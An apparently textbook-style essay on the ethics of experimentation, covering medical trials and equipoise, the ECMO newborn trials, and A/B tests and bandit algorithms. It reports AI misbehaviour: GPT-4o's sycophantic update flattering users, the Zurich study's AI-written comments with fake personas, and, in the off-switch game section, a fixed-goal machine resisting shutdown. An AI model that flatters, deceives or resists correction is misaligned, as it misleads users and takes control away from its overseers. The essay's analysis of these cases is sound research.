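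Deciding in advance how to respond to information is often a better remedy than refusing to look. Before Jill opens the laboratory's report, she can write down what she will prescribe for each result and ask a colleague to hold her to it. She then still benefits from a good test and is less likely to be swayed by a poor one.

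## Medical trials and the risk borne by patients

When no laboratory test can show which of two treatments works better, often the only way to find out is to give each to some patients and compare the results. The most reliable method is a randomized trial, which assigns the treatments by chance. If doctors chose instead, they might give the new treatment mainly to healthier patients, which would make it look better than it was.

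In *Evidence, Belief, and Action* (2002), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman describes a conflict created by random assignment. Each patient ought to get the treatment that best meets her needs, as she and her doctor judge them, but in a trial neither of them chooses it. She may get worse care so that people who fall ill later can get better care.

### Whose uncertainty counts

In 1974, Charles Fried proposed that a doctor may enter a patient in a trial if the doctor is genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a state known as equipoise. If the treatments are equally good bets, the patient loses nothing by leaving the choice to chance.

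*Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) shows how hard it is for a doctor to stay exactly undecided between two treatments. Researchers usually propose a trial because something suggests that the new treatment is better. Even a doctor who starts out exactly undecided will lean one way as soon as a patient on one treatment recovers and a patient on the other does not. That first pair of patients counts for as much in the final statistics as the last pair, so a doctor who has qualms near the end of a trial should have had them near the beginning. Freedman mentions a breast cancer trial that closed after enrolling too few patients, largely because the doctors running it already preferred one treatment.

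In many trials, the doctors don't see the early results, which go only to a committee. Freedman thinks this doesn't relieve doctors of responsibility, because they have a duty to find out what matters to a patient's treatment as well as to use what they know. A doctor who agrees not to see the results is like one who doesn't call the laboratory for a patient's test results, or like the artillery officer who would rather not look at the drone pictures.

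Freedman's alternative is clinical equipoise, which is honest disagreement among medical experts about which treatment is better. A trial may begin if the experts disagree and its results can be expected to settle the matter. Clinical equipoise ends when the evidence would convince any open-minded expert. Until then, a doctor may enroll patients even if she would want the new treatment for her own family, as long as she recognizes that competent colleagues prefer the old one. In Freedman's view, a preference based on a hunch has no ethical weight, because good medicine depends on evidence that convinces the profession. Patients may disagree, since many would like to know what their doctor would choose. That seems a good reason to tell them the doctor's preference, but not necessarily to forbid the trial.

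*Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) combines the two tests. Under its proposal, an ethics committee should approve a trial only if experts disagree, and a doctor should offer a patient a place only if the doctor is uncertain too. But this brings back the original problem, because if half of all doctors were sure of one treatment and half were sure of the other, none of them could enroll anybody, even though a trial would be especially useful.

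### Research without equipoise

Miller and Brody think it is a mistake to judge research by the standards of treatment (*Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, 2007). Researchers may choose a patient's drug at random and avoid finding out which one she is taking, which no good doctor would do in ordinary treatment. Trials also involve blood samples, and sometimes lumbar punctures, that don't benefit the participants. Some researchers infect healthy volunteers to test vaccines. A researcher with all the duties of a treating doctor could do none of this.

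They also separate two ideas that equipoise combines: that a trial needs an open question, and that nobody in it should get a treatment known to be inferior. A trial may compare a new antidepressant with a placebo to find out whether the drug works at all, even though the placebo group goes without drugs known to work. Comparing the new drug with an old one might not answer this question. Depression comes and goes, and many patients improve on a placebo, so equal results in both groups could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did.

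Miller and Brody would replace equipoise with a ban on exploitation. They would let researchers pursue knowledge for the benefit of future patients if the study is valuable and sound, the risks are not excessive, and participants consent. They admit that their account of exploitation needs more work, and it is especially unclear how much risk is excessive.

In Jill's case, both kinds of equipoise forbid trying drug B on one patient for the sake of later ones, because drug A is plainly the best choice for each patient. Miller and Brody would surely call the risk excessive, but their principle leaves open whether a 1% risk of death would also be excessive, or whether that depends on how many people would benefit.

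### One patient or a whole policy

Hellman objects that clinical equipoise concerns what experts should believe, while a patient has to decide what to do. Doubt about whether a drug works doesn't make a patient indifferent between taking it and not. If she has a deadly disease, she may have good reason to try a harmless drug that probably won't work, just as a nurse may rightly treat a child for malaria when the child probably doesn't have it.

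The philosopher Fred Gifford argues that clinical equipoise also ends too early to give researchers the knowledge they need. Evidence may be strong enough to guide the treatment of one patient who needs it now, but too weak to justify approving a drug for everyone. In an extreme case, all the experts share the same background beliefs and are exactly undecided. The first slight difference between the trial's two groups would then lead them all to favor one treatment, and the trial would have to stop before anyone had learned much.

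The value of information explains why a patient's choice and a health service's policy can reasonably differ. If a patient needs treatment today and the two treatments differ only in which is more likely to work, a 60% chance that B is better is reason enough to choose B. A health service can wait for more evidence, and a mistake would affect thousands of people. It mainly needs a better estimate of the value of further evidence, rather than a different standard of proof.

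Alex John London and Emily Evans answer Hellman by pointing out that experts can also disagree about a particular patient. One doctor may firmly recommend treatment A for her and another may recommend B just as firmly. If she has no reason to trust one more than the other, she could toss a coin. A trial that assigns her treatment at random leaves her no worse off, and London thinks it would be paternalistic to stop her from entering. If A would be dangerous for her in particular, the experts would agree on B, and she should stay out of the trial. This is a good answer to Hellman, but it doesn't help Gifford, because it doesn't explain how a trial could continue once the experts agreed.

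In *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023) place each expert on a scale from 0 to 100% by how confident she is that the new treatment is better. A trial respects the patients' welfare if there is a reasonable minority of experts on each side of 50%, but it may still not be worth running. If all the experts are close to 50% because good evidence shows that the treatments are about equally good, a trial would waste money. If their opinions are spread over the whole scale, a single trial may not convince them, and laboratory research might be a better start.

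A trial is more likely to be worthwhile if experts are split into two camps over which treatment is better. For example, specialists in cancer drugs and specialists in radiation may favor different treatments for the same cancer. Where both treatments are already in common use, the one a patient gets may depend on which specialist she happens to see, so a trial only replaces one kind of chance with another. But London and colleagues warn that the longer such a division lasts, the harder it can be to run a trial or to persuade either side to accept the result.

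### An artificial lung for newborns

The most famous dispute about these principles concerns extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO. An ECMO machine drains a patient's blood, adds oxygen and returns it to the body, so the lungs can rest. By the early 1980s, Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan and two other centers had used it on 55 infants who were close to death. Of the 40 who weighed more than 2 kg at birth, 28 survived. Bartlett's team believed that at least 80% of such infants would die on conventional care, which relied on a ventilator, and they did not want to withhold ECMO from half the infants just to complete a trial.

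Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, used "randomized play-the-winner", which resembles the bandit algorithms that shift towards whichever option is doing well. It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. Each draw decides an infant's treatment, and the ball goes back. The statisticians then add an ECMO ball if the infant survives on ECMO or dies on conventional care, and otherwise add a conventional ball. They stop drawing once they have added ten balls of one kind.

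The first infant drew ECMO and survived, which made the odds 2 to 1 in favor of ECMO. The second drew conventional care and died, and the odds became 3 to 1. The next eight all drew ECMO and survived, bringing the number of added ECMO balls to ten. Two more infants then received ECMO without a draw, and both survived. The article's summary describes all 11 ECMO infants as randomly assigned, but only nine were. Survival here means living until discharge from the hospital, and three of the 11 died later.

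One infant is far too few to show how well conventional care works. The method made such a result fairly likely. If ECMO always succeeds and conventional care always fails, the chance of drawing conventional care falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/4 and so on, so ten draws have a 36% chance of assigning no more than one infant to it. Bartlett and colleagues admitted that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. They still concluded that they had proved ECMO better, but that conclusion depended mainly on the high death rates they had seen in the past.

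### Boston and Britain

Doctors at two Harvard hospitals in Boston were not convinced by the Michigan study. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, reports that the one infant who received conventional care in Michigan was the sickest in the study. Another hospital had recently used a modified form of ventilation to treat 15 infants with the same kind of lung failure, and all of them had survived. However, 11 of the 13 most severe cases at the Boston hospitals in 1982 and 1983 had died.

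The Boston team therefore ran its own trial. They randomly assigned infants to the two treatments in roughly equal numbers until four had died on one of them, and then gave all later infants the other. The British trial followed in the 1990s.

| Trial | Deaths on conventional care | Deaths on ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, while chance decided | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Boston, after the fourth death | – | 1 of 20 |
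| Britain | 54 of 92 (59%) | 30 of 93 (32%) |

Of the Boston infants on conventional care, 40% died, compared with 85% of the earlier cases. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few infants, but it suggests that doctors were right to be wary of relying on past death rates.

*UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) describes a trial of ECMO in 185 infants from 55 hospitals. Infants in the ECMO group went to one of five specialist centers, where 84% of them received ECMO, and the others stayed where they were and received conventional care. The organizers stopped enrolling infants early, in November 1995, when an independent committee saw a clear advantage for ECMO. One extra infant survived for every three or four in the ECMO group. If the infants on conventional care had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about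 30 of them would have died instead of 54.

Mugford, Elbourne and Field reviewed four trials in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* and found that the treatment (ECMO) cut the risk of death by more than half. The benefit was unclear for infants with a hole in the diaphragm, a condition that stops the lungs from developing normally. In the British trial, the ECMO group was still doing better at age seven, though by then nearly half of all the children had died or were severely disabled.

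### When the evidence was enough

The statistician Donald Berry, commenting on Ware's article, argued that the evidence was sufficient before the Boston trial began and that assigning infants to conventional care there was unethical. He gave more weight than Ware did to past death rates. He also pointed to ten infants who met the Michigan criteria after that study ended. The eight who received ECMO survived and the other two died, though treatment was not assigned at random.

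Ware thought that the evidence became sufficient during the Boston trial. He imagined someone who initially thought ECMO was equally likely to be worse than conventional care, just as good, or better. After the first 19 infants, this person should be 89% confident that it was better and only 1% confident that it was worse. Ware found it hard to defend randomizing any more infants, although a standard statistical test gave a *p*-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

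These figures measure only survival. ECMO can cause bleeding in the brain, and many British doctors feared that it would save infants who would then be severely disabled. Because experts still disagreed, the British trial was permissible under clinical equipoise. But a parent who had seen the Boston results might still have wanted ECMO, which Britain's five centers offered to newborns only within the trial. Enrolled infants had an even chance of receiving a treatment that their doctors had been reluctant to use, but parents couldn't guarantee it by refusing to take part.

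Anyone already convinced that ECMO worked better had little to learn from the British trial, but it could still save lives by persuading other doctors. Assuming the same difference in death rates, the trial would have saved more lives than the 24 or so extra deaths in the conventional group if it led to ECMO for more than 92 later infants who would otherwise have gone without it. This doesn't settle whether the trial was fair to the infants in it, who gained nothing from what doctors later learned.

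Consent is a separate problem. In Michigan and Boston, researchers asked for consent only from the parents of infants randomly assigned to ECMO, to spare distressed families a discussion of a treatment their child might not get. As a result, the parents of the four infants who died on conventional care in Boston had never agreed to random assignment. Ware defends this approach but admits that withholding the information raises difficult questions. Expert disagreement can make it reasonable for a family to accept random assignment, but it doesn't show that researchers may enroll the family without asking.

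Changing the odds as results come in can reduce the number of patients who get the worse treatment. *The Story of ECMO*, a later review, presents the Michigan trial's method as a way to minimize the ethical dilemma, but the dilemma remains. By the tenth infant, the odds were 10 to 1 in favor of ECMO. If the evidence justified those odds, it is hard to see why one infant in 11 should still have got conventional care, and if it didn't, doctors would have learned more from equal odds. Ware quotes some statisticians who similarly hold that the odds should stay constant for as long as chance assignment is justified at all. Shifting odds can also mislead researchers if the patients who enroll later are sicker or healthier than those who enrolled earlier.

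### Judging trials by the value of information

Clinical equipoise permits a trial when experts disagree. A value-of-information rule would permit one when the expected benefit of better decisions outweighed the burdens of inquiry, including harm to participants, so one rule can permit a trial that the other forbids.

In a hypothetical case, every expert is 90% confident that the standard treatment saves two more lives per 100 patients than an alternative, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the alternative saves ten more. On average, the standard treatment saves 0.8 more lives per 100 ((0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 10)), so no expert would prescribe the alternative, and the requirement of clinical equipoise rules out a trial. A trial that gave 500 patients the alternative would cause four more deaths in expectation. But if it settled the question for 10,000 later patients, it would have a 10% chance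 of saving 1,000 of them, or 100 lives in expectation. The value-of-information rule strongly favors the trial because the experts, although they agree, may all be wrong.

Suppose two groups of doctors prescribe different cold remedies, and each group is sure that its own shortens a cold by an hour. If each group will treat 500 more patients, a perfect trial can save at most 500 hours of cold symptoms. The trial isn't worth running if it takes 2,000 hours of staff and patient time. A rule that required only disagreement among doctors would permit it, but London and colleagues would rule it out because they also require a trial to have enough social value.

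The value-of-information rule is better at identifying which questions are worth a trial, but it does not account for who bears the risk. It permits both the trial with 500 patients, who each accept an extra 0.8% risk of death on average, and Jill's experiment, in which one person faces a 50% chance of death so that 27 others can get rid of a rash. The rule therefore needs a separate limit on the risk that researchers may ask any one person to take.

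Consent could partly justify the risk that patients bear in a trial. The statistician Paul Meier thought that most people would give up a modest expected gain to help others learn something valuable. Freedman doubted that enough patients would be so generous, especially among the very ill. Infants can't volunteer, so a parent who thinks ECMO is the better treatment would have to accept a worse chance of survival on the child's behalf.

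## Experiments on users: A/B tests and bandit algorithms

The ECMO trials involved a few hundred infants, and doctors argued about them for years. Technology companies experiment on far more people and usually don't tell them. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Power Analysis is Essential* that Microsoft alone runs 100,000 such experiments a year. Many compare small things like the color of a button, but companies also use them to compare versions of a chatbot that people ask for personal advice.

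### Two ways to compare two versions

An A/B test randomly shows each user one of two versions of a service and compares the results. Suppose a website has 2,000 users and two versions of its help page. Version A solves a user's problem 50% of the time and version B 60%, but nobody knows this yet. If the company gives each version to 1,000 users, it can expect 500 + 600 = 1,100 successes. It could expect 1,200 if it gave everyone version B, so the even split results in 100 fewer successes on average.

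The company can forgo fewer successes by stopping the test early. Kohavi and colleagues use the rule of thumb that each version needs 16σ²/δ² users, where σ is the standard deviation of the result across users and δ is the smallest difference the company wants an 80% chance of detecting. When success rates are near 50%, σ² is about 0.25, so detecting a difference of 10 percentage points requires 16 × 0.25/0.1² = 400 users per version. If the company tests 800 users and gives everyone else the version that did better, it forgoes about 40 successes.

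Real differences between versions are usually small, and detecting them requires large tests. One published test, based on 919 visits, found that rounding the corners of square buttons increased clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated it three times, each with about two million users or more. The increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant. A test that is too small still gives some people the worse version, and the company may learn nothing from it or draw a false conclusion.

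A bandit algorithm learns which option is best while using the options, moving towards those that do well. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler with several machines has to find out which pays best while she plays. One popular method is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. It works like this:

1. At the start, treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each version.
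2. When a user arrives, draw one possible success rate at random for each version, so that likelier rates come up more often.
3. Show the user the version with the higher draw.
4. Record whether it succeeded, conditionalize on the result, and go back to step 2 for the next user.

After *s* successes and *f* failures, the average of the possible success rates, weighted by their probabilities, is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). Suppose A has succeeded with 9 of its first 20 users and B with 12 of 20. Their averages are 10/22 (45%) and 13/22 (59%), but either could still be the better version, and A will get the higher draw about one time in six. The chance that a user sees a version equals the probability, given the results so far, that it is the better one, so A appears less often as the evidence against it builds up.

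With 2,000 users, Thompson sampling would show A to about 200 of them on average and forgo about 20 successes. But the margin of error for A's success rate would be about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3 if an even split showed A to 1,000 users. The lost precision hardly matters to a company that only wants to use the better page, but a researcher who needs to know how much worse A is, or whether it is worse for everyone, would prefer the even split.

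Computer scientists call the expected successes that a method forgoes its regret. If μₜ* is the success rate of the best version for user *t*, and μₜ is the success rate of the version that user got, then over *T* users:

Regret = Σₜ (μₜ* − μₜ)

In this example, each user who sees A adds 0.1 to the regret.

| Method | Users who see A | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one version for everyone by guesswork | 0 or 2,000 | 0 or 200 (average 100) |
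| Split all 2,000 users evenly | 1,000 | 100 |
| Split 800 evenly, then use the winner | about 400 | about 40 |
| Thompson sampling | roughly 200 | roughly 20 |

### The case for testing on half

Guessing which of two versions is better and giving it to everyone has the same average regret as splitting all the users evenly between them, but the company learns much less. Yet people often protest when a company tests two versions and say nothing when it imposes one of them on everybody. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion" in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015).

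Meyer's *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015) imagines an employer who wants her staff to save more for retirement. She suspects that telling them how much colleagues their age are saving would help. She could put this information in everyone's annual letter, or in nobody's, without asking permission. Meyer argues that if both policies are acceptable, it should also be acceptable to toss a coin for each employee and see which letter works. The employer could have sent either letter to everyone anyway, without their consent to its unknown effects. *Terracotta*, an article about software for classroom research, similarly argues that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class is also experimenting, but without a comparison group.

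Intuition is a poor substitute for a test. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the education company Pearson randomly assigned schools to software that did or didn't display encouraging messages. Students who didn't see the messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had relied on intuition, it might have given every student the less effective software, and probably nobody would have complained.

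Meyer defends only some experiments. The risk must be low, the people tested must belong to the group that will benefit from the results, and it must be impossible to ask for consent without spoiling the test. She also wants people with no stake in the project to review it beforehand and companies to tell the subjects afterwards. Some practices shouldn't go ahead in any form, even as experiments. If Facebook wanted to adjust its users' feeds to swing an election, the right response would be to stop it.

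Critics doubt that companies will respect these limits. The US regulation that requires ethics committees to review much university research doesn't cover most product tests. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, users in A/B tests on social media don't consent, rarely know about the test and have no protection as research subjects, though the risk is usually minimal. In response to Meyer, the law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to get more money out of their customers. Customers don't benefit from what a company learns by testing ten ways to hide the "cancel subscription" button.

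Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* argues that releasing generative AI to the public is an experiment on society, with no formal way to consider the possible harms. Taylor and Meyer both think an untested product exposes people to unknown risks, but Meyer's argument helps justify a test, while Taylor's makes the release harder to justify.

### Facebook and Reddit

In a study published in 2014, Facebook and researchers at Cornell University slightly changed the amount of positive or negative language that some users saw in their news feeds for a week. About 700,000 users took part without knowing it. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* recounts that the emotions people saw only slightly affected the emotions they expressed. After a public outcry, Facebook apologized and promised to revise its internal reviews.

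Meyer's argument fits this case fairly well. Facebook was already deciding what people saw, and earlier studies had conflicting results on whether the feed harmed them. Some suggested that friends' cheerful posts made people feel worse about their own lives, and others suggested that gloomy posts made people gloomier. Only Facebook could run a large experiment to find out. Even so, Meyer thinks the researchers should have sought an independent review and told the users about the experiment afterwards, neither of which would have spoiled the results.

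The University of Zurich's experiment is much harder to defend. Willison (2025) reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They wanted to know how persuasive AI could be. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025.

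The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They said disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. A university ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal, and at first saw no good reason to suppress the findings. After further criticism, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer was considering legal action.

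Meyer's comparison doesn't help the researchers, because without the experiment no one on the forum would have encountered their fake rape victims. Forum members gained nothing to offset the deception, and they may have lost some trust that they were arguing with people. The moderators could have consented on the forum's behalf without alerting individual users, though they would probably have refused.

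The Zurich researchers could also have used less intrusive methods. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method would not show how real people respond to an AI in a live argument, so the Zurich researchers might have learned more from theirs, but they could have paid volunteers to debate with the AI instead. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Reddit study unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but they defend experiments that researchers conduct openly.

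### Do people object to experiments or to bad options?

Meyer and colleagues looked for the A/B illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was, from 1 to 5. In the first study, which had 413 participants, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. The average rating was 3.93 if he printed the precautions on the doctors' badges and 4.35 if he put them on posters, but 2.74 if he assigned patients at random to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster.

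In the four studies where the researchers categorized people's reasons, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although the patients in those stories hadn't agreed to anything either. Meyer and colleagues found a similar pattern among healthcare workers, and in stories about genetic tests, self-driving cars and poverty, but no clear effect in a story about basic income.

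Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. If a restaurant serves everyone a dairy dessert, or everyone a peanut dessert, 30% will object. If it assigns the two desserts at random, 60% will object, even though none of them objects to experiments. The figures for the retirement letters fit this explanation. About 19.4% of participants objected to each policy and 36.8% objected to the experiment, close to the 38.8% who would object to at least one policy if nobody objected to both.

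The right comparison is therefore between how a person rates the experiment and how she rates the policy she likes less. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate this comparison. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the nine scenarios, measured how closely the two ratings were correlated, and used that correlation to pair up the original participants. Experiments then scored 3.48 on average and the less-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion had disappeared.

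The objection to experiments remained in the other two scenarios, about hospital infections and blood pressure drugs. Dietvorst and colleagues blame the way the stories were written, because the experiment version is the only one in which the hospital director has two possible reminders and withholds one from each patient for no stated reason. Meyer's team rejected the claim that the new analysis had fixed a problem, saying it had combined new data with some of theirs to reach a different conclusion. In 2020, Patrick Heck, Meyer and two colleagues published another article arguing that people object to experiments even when they approve of both policies.

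Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis then ran seven online studies using medical scenarios. They recruited people in several Western countries, whereas the earlier studies had used only Americans. They found an aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, according to *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, an account from Aarhus BSS, the university faculty where two of them work. They found no general aversion in the other six, which they had changed by, for example, describing the decision in the past tense and offering more responses. They concluded in 2023 that the aversion doesn't generalize.

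Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that these studies changed too many things at once. Participants had to rate several hospitals on six measures each, and may have stopped paying attention. Some of the measures still showed an aversion. The argument continued in 2024 with *Reply to Vogt et al*, whose subtitle is a question about what it means for a phenomenon to generalize.

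Both sides' results can be right, because the aversion appears reliably with some scenarios and disappears when researchers change the details. Researchers haven't yet established which details matter. For a company that wants to avoid an outcry, the most useful advice comes from Dietvorst and colleagues, who recommend leaving out any version that people would object to by itself. The dating site OkCupid, for example, ran an experiment in which it recommended people to each other as good matches although its own algorithm rated them as bad ones, a lie that would have been no better if the site had told it to everyone.

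However, the surveys can't show whether experiments are wrong. People who object to a harmless test may be mistaken, and a harmful test is still harmful if people don't object to it.

### What a favorable test can miss

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several changes in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. This probably made the model more agreeable, because people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

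OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured flattery. Some of the expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over these impressions and launched the update. It started to withdraw the update within a few days and later said that launching had been the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

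An experiment informs people only about what it measures. Suppose that 60% of users give a flattering model a thumbs-up, compared with 50% for a franker one, and that each thumbs-up reflects one unit of benefit. Suppose also that flattery leads one user in 100 to make a bad decision that does her 20 units of harm a month later. For every 1,000 users, the flattering model earns 100 more thumbs-up but does 10 × 20 = 200 units of harm. An A/B test that counts only thumbs-up would favor the flattering model. Testing a million users would measure its advantage more precisely but still miss the harm. A bandit algorithm would make matters worse by steering almost everyone to the flattering model before anybody had looked at the results.

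This is not a counterexample to Good's theorem. If OpenAI had taken into account that people enjoy flattery, it could have given the thumbs ratings less weight, and the test would have done no harm. OpenAI accepts that it was responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly. It promised to measure flattery before future launches and to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

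Companies may also choose a measure because it suits them. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that A/B tests usually track whether people keep using a product, so repeated testing could produce chatbots that are good at keeping users rather than helping them. This could happen without anyone intending it. If a company keeps every small change that makes people return more often, it will keep changes that make them dependent along with those that make the chatbot useful. The company could measure the accuracy of the answers instead, but that takes more work.

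Two disputes in 2026 involved Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. In March, *Anthropic, Do Not A/B Test My Workflow* (2026) objected to unannounced tests on features that programmers pay for and rely on at work, and asked for notice and a way to opt out. In April, some visitors to Anthropic's pricing page saw that its $20-a-month plan no longer included Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of growth later said this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups.

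Neither test seems dangerous, but Meyer's argument supports the feature test more strongly than the pricing test. Programmers may benefit if Anthropic finds out which version of a feature works better, and telling them that tests take place, without saying who is in which group, would probably not distort the results much. A pricing test mainly shows how much a company can charge or leave out before people stop buying, so the customers in it have less to gain.

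### Who bears the cost of exploration

Regret adds up losses without regard to who suffers them. It is 20 whether 200 people each lose a tenth of a success or one person suffers a loss of 20 and nobody else loses anything. With Thompson sampling, the earliest users have an almost even chance of getting the worse version, while the last few hardly ever see it. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, raises concerns about systems that run such experiments automatically, especially in transport and healthcare, where large populations may depend on them.

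*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that the burden of exploration can fall on a minority. In its example, an app sends drivers to the same destination over one of two bridges and doesn't know which is quicker. Out of 10,000 drivers, the majority of 9,500 can reach only the top bridge. Of the other 500, 475 can reach only the bottom bridge and 25 can use either.

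The app uses an "optimistic" algorithm, which scores each bridge by its average result so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the number of trips grows. The majority's trips soon provide plenty of data about the top bridge, so the bottom one keeps a larger bonus and the app tends to send the 25 drivers there to learn more. If the minority had the app to themselves, most of the data would be about the bottom bridge, and the app would tend to send the 25 over the top one. Including the majority's data therefore makes these drivers worse off if the top bridge is quicker and better off if the bottom one is.

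Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always do nearly as well for the minority as the better of these two arrangements, so some unfairness is unavoidable. But they don't show that the unfairness is serious, because the losses in their proof are small. With 10,000 drivers, the bridges' success rates differ by only 1 percentage point, so the 25 drivers together lose at most a quarter of a successful trip. With a million drivers, such drivers could lose at most 2.5 trips.

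One way to spare current users is to stop exploring and always show the version that looks best so far. This "greedy" method can settle permanently on the worse version. Suppose the website tries each help page on one user, and A succeeds while B fails, which has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance. B's observed success rate is then zero, and A's can never fall that low, so every later user gets A, the worse page.

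The greedy method works much better if users differ enough. The page that looks best for a beginner may not look best for an expert, so the website keeps learning about both pages without giving anyone a page it expects to be worse. Raghavan and colleagues prove that, with enough random variation of this kind, the greedy method does almost as well as any other, and the harm to minorities nearly disappears. Their proof assumes that results depend linearly on the characteristics of users and options, so a company would have to check whether its own case was similar.

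Companies can also limit the harm by testing on fewer people, stopping as soon as the answer is clear, and dropping any version they have reason to think is harmful. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would sometimes ask for volunteers to try a model before its launch. Volunteers know what they are agreeing to, but they may like new features more than other people do, which could make the results misleading. None of these measures limits how much harm a single person can suffer, so risky experiments need a separate limit on that, as medical trials do.

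Volunteers can't consent for bystanders either. Researchers use "safe exploration" to mean limiting the harm a system does while it learns, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) uses self-driving cars as an example. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, during a test drive. Even if all of Uber's customers had consented to the test, she would have had no say in it.

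## Whether uncertainty about human wishes makes a machine defer

An AI assistant that works for one person can find out what she wants by asking her, whereas a company runs an A/B test to find out what its users want. Some researchers hope that a machine that aims to satisfy people's wishes, but is unsure what they are, will ask before it acts and let people stop it, because it will calculate that this serves its aim better. Their argument applies Good's theorem.

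### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, consider a machine whose only goal is to maximize a person's utility, although it doesn't know exactly what she values. It has three options:

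- It can act at once.
- It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.
- It can propose the act and let her decide whether to allow it or switch the machine off. This is deference.

Write *U* for the act's utility to her, which she knows and the machine doesn't. If she is rational, she will allow the act when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. The machine can therefore expect E[*U*] from acting at once and E[max(*U*, 0)] from deferring, and

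E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring is at least as good as either alternative, and strictly better if the machine thinks the act could turn out good or bad. Her decision provides information, as the result of Jill's blood test does. Lightning would switch the machine off whether the act was good or bad, so the machine has no similar reason to leave itself exposed to it.

Neth illustrates the game with an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the hotel's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of saying yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

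Suppose Rob is more confident, and the range is −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The gain from asking is the chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, multiplied by how much she would dislike it on average. This was 0.4 × 20 = 8 in the first case and is only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in the second. If interrupting her reduced the value of asking by 1, Rob should ask in the first case but not in the second. The absence of any such reduction is one of the assumptions that *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) identifies as crucial to the result, along with a rational human and a game that lasts only one round.

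Designers could make a machine ask more often by making it less sure of what people want, but this would also make it less useful. *The Off-Switch Game* concludes that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. The machine loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

### When the answer may be wrong

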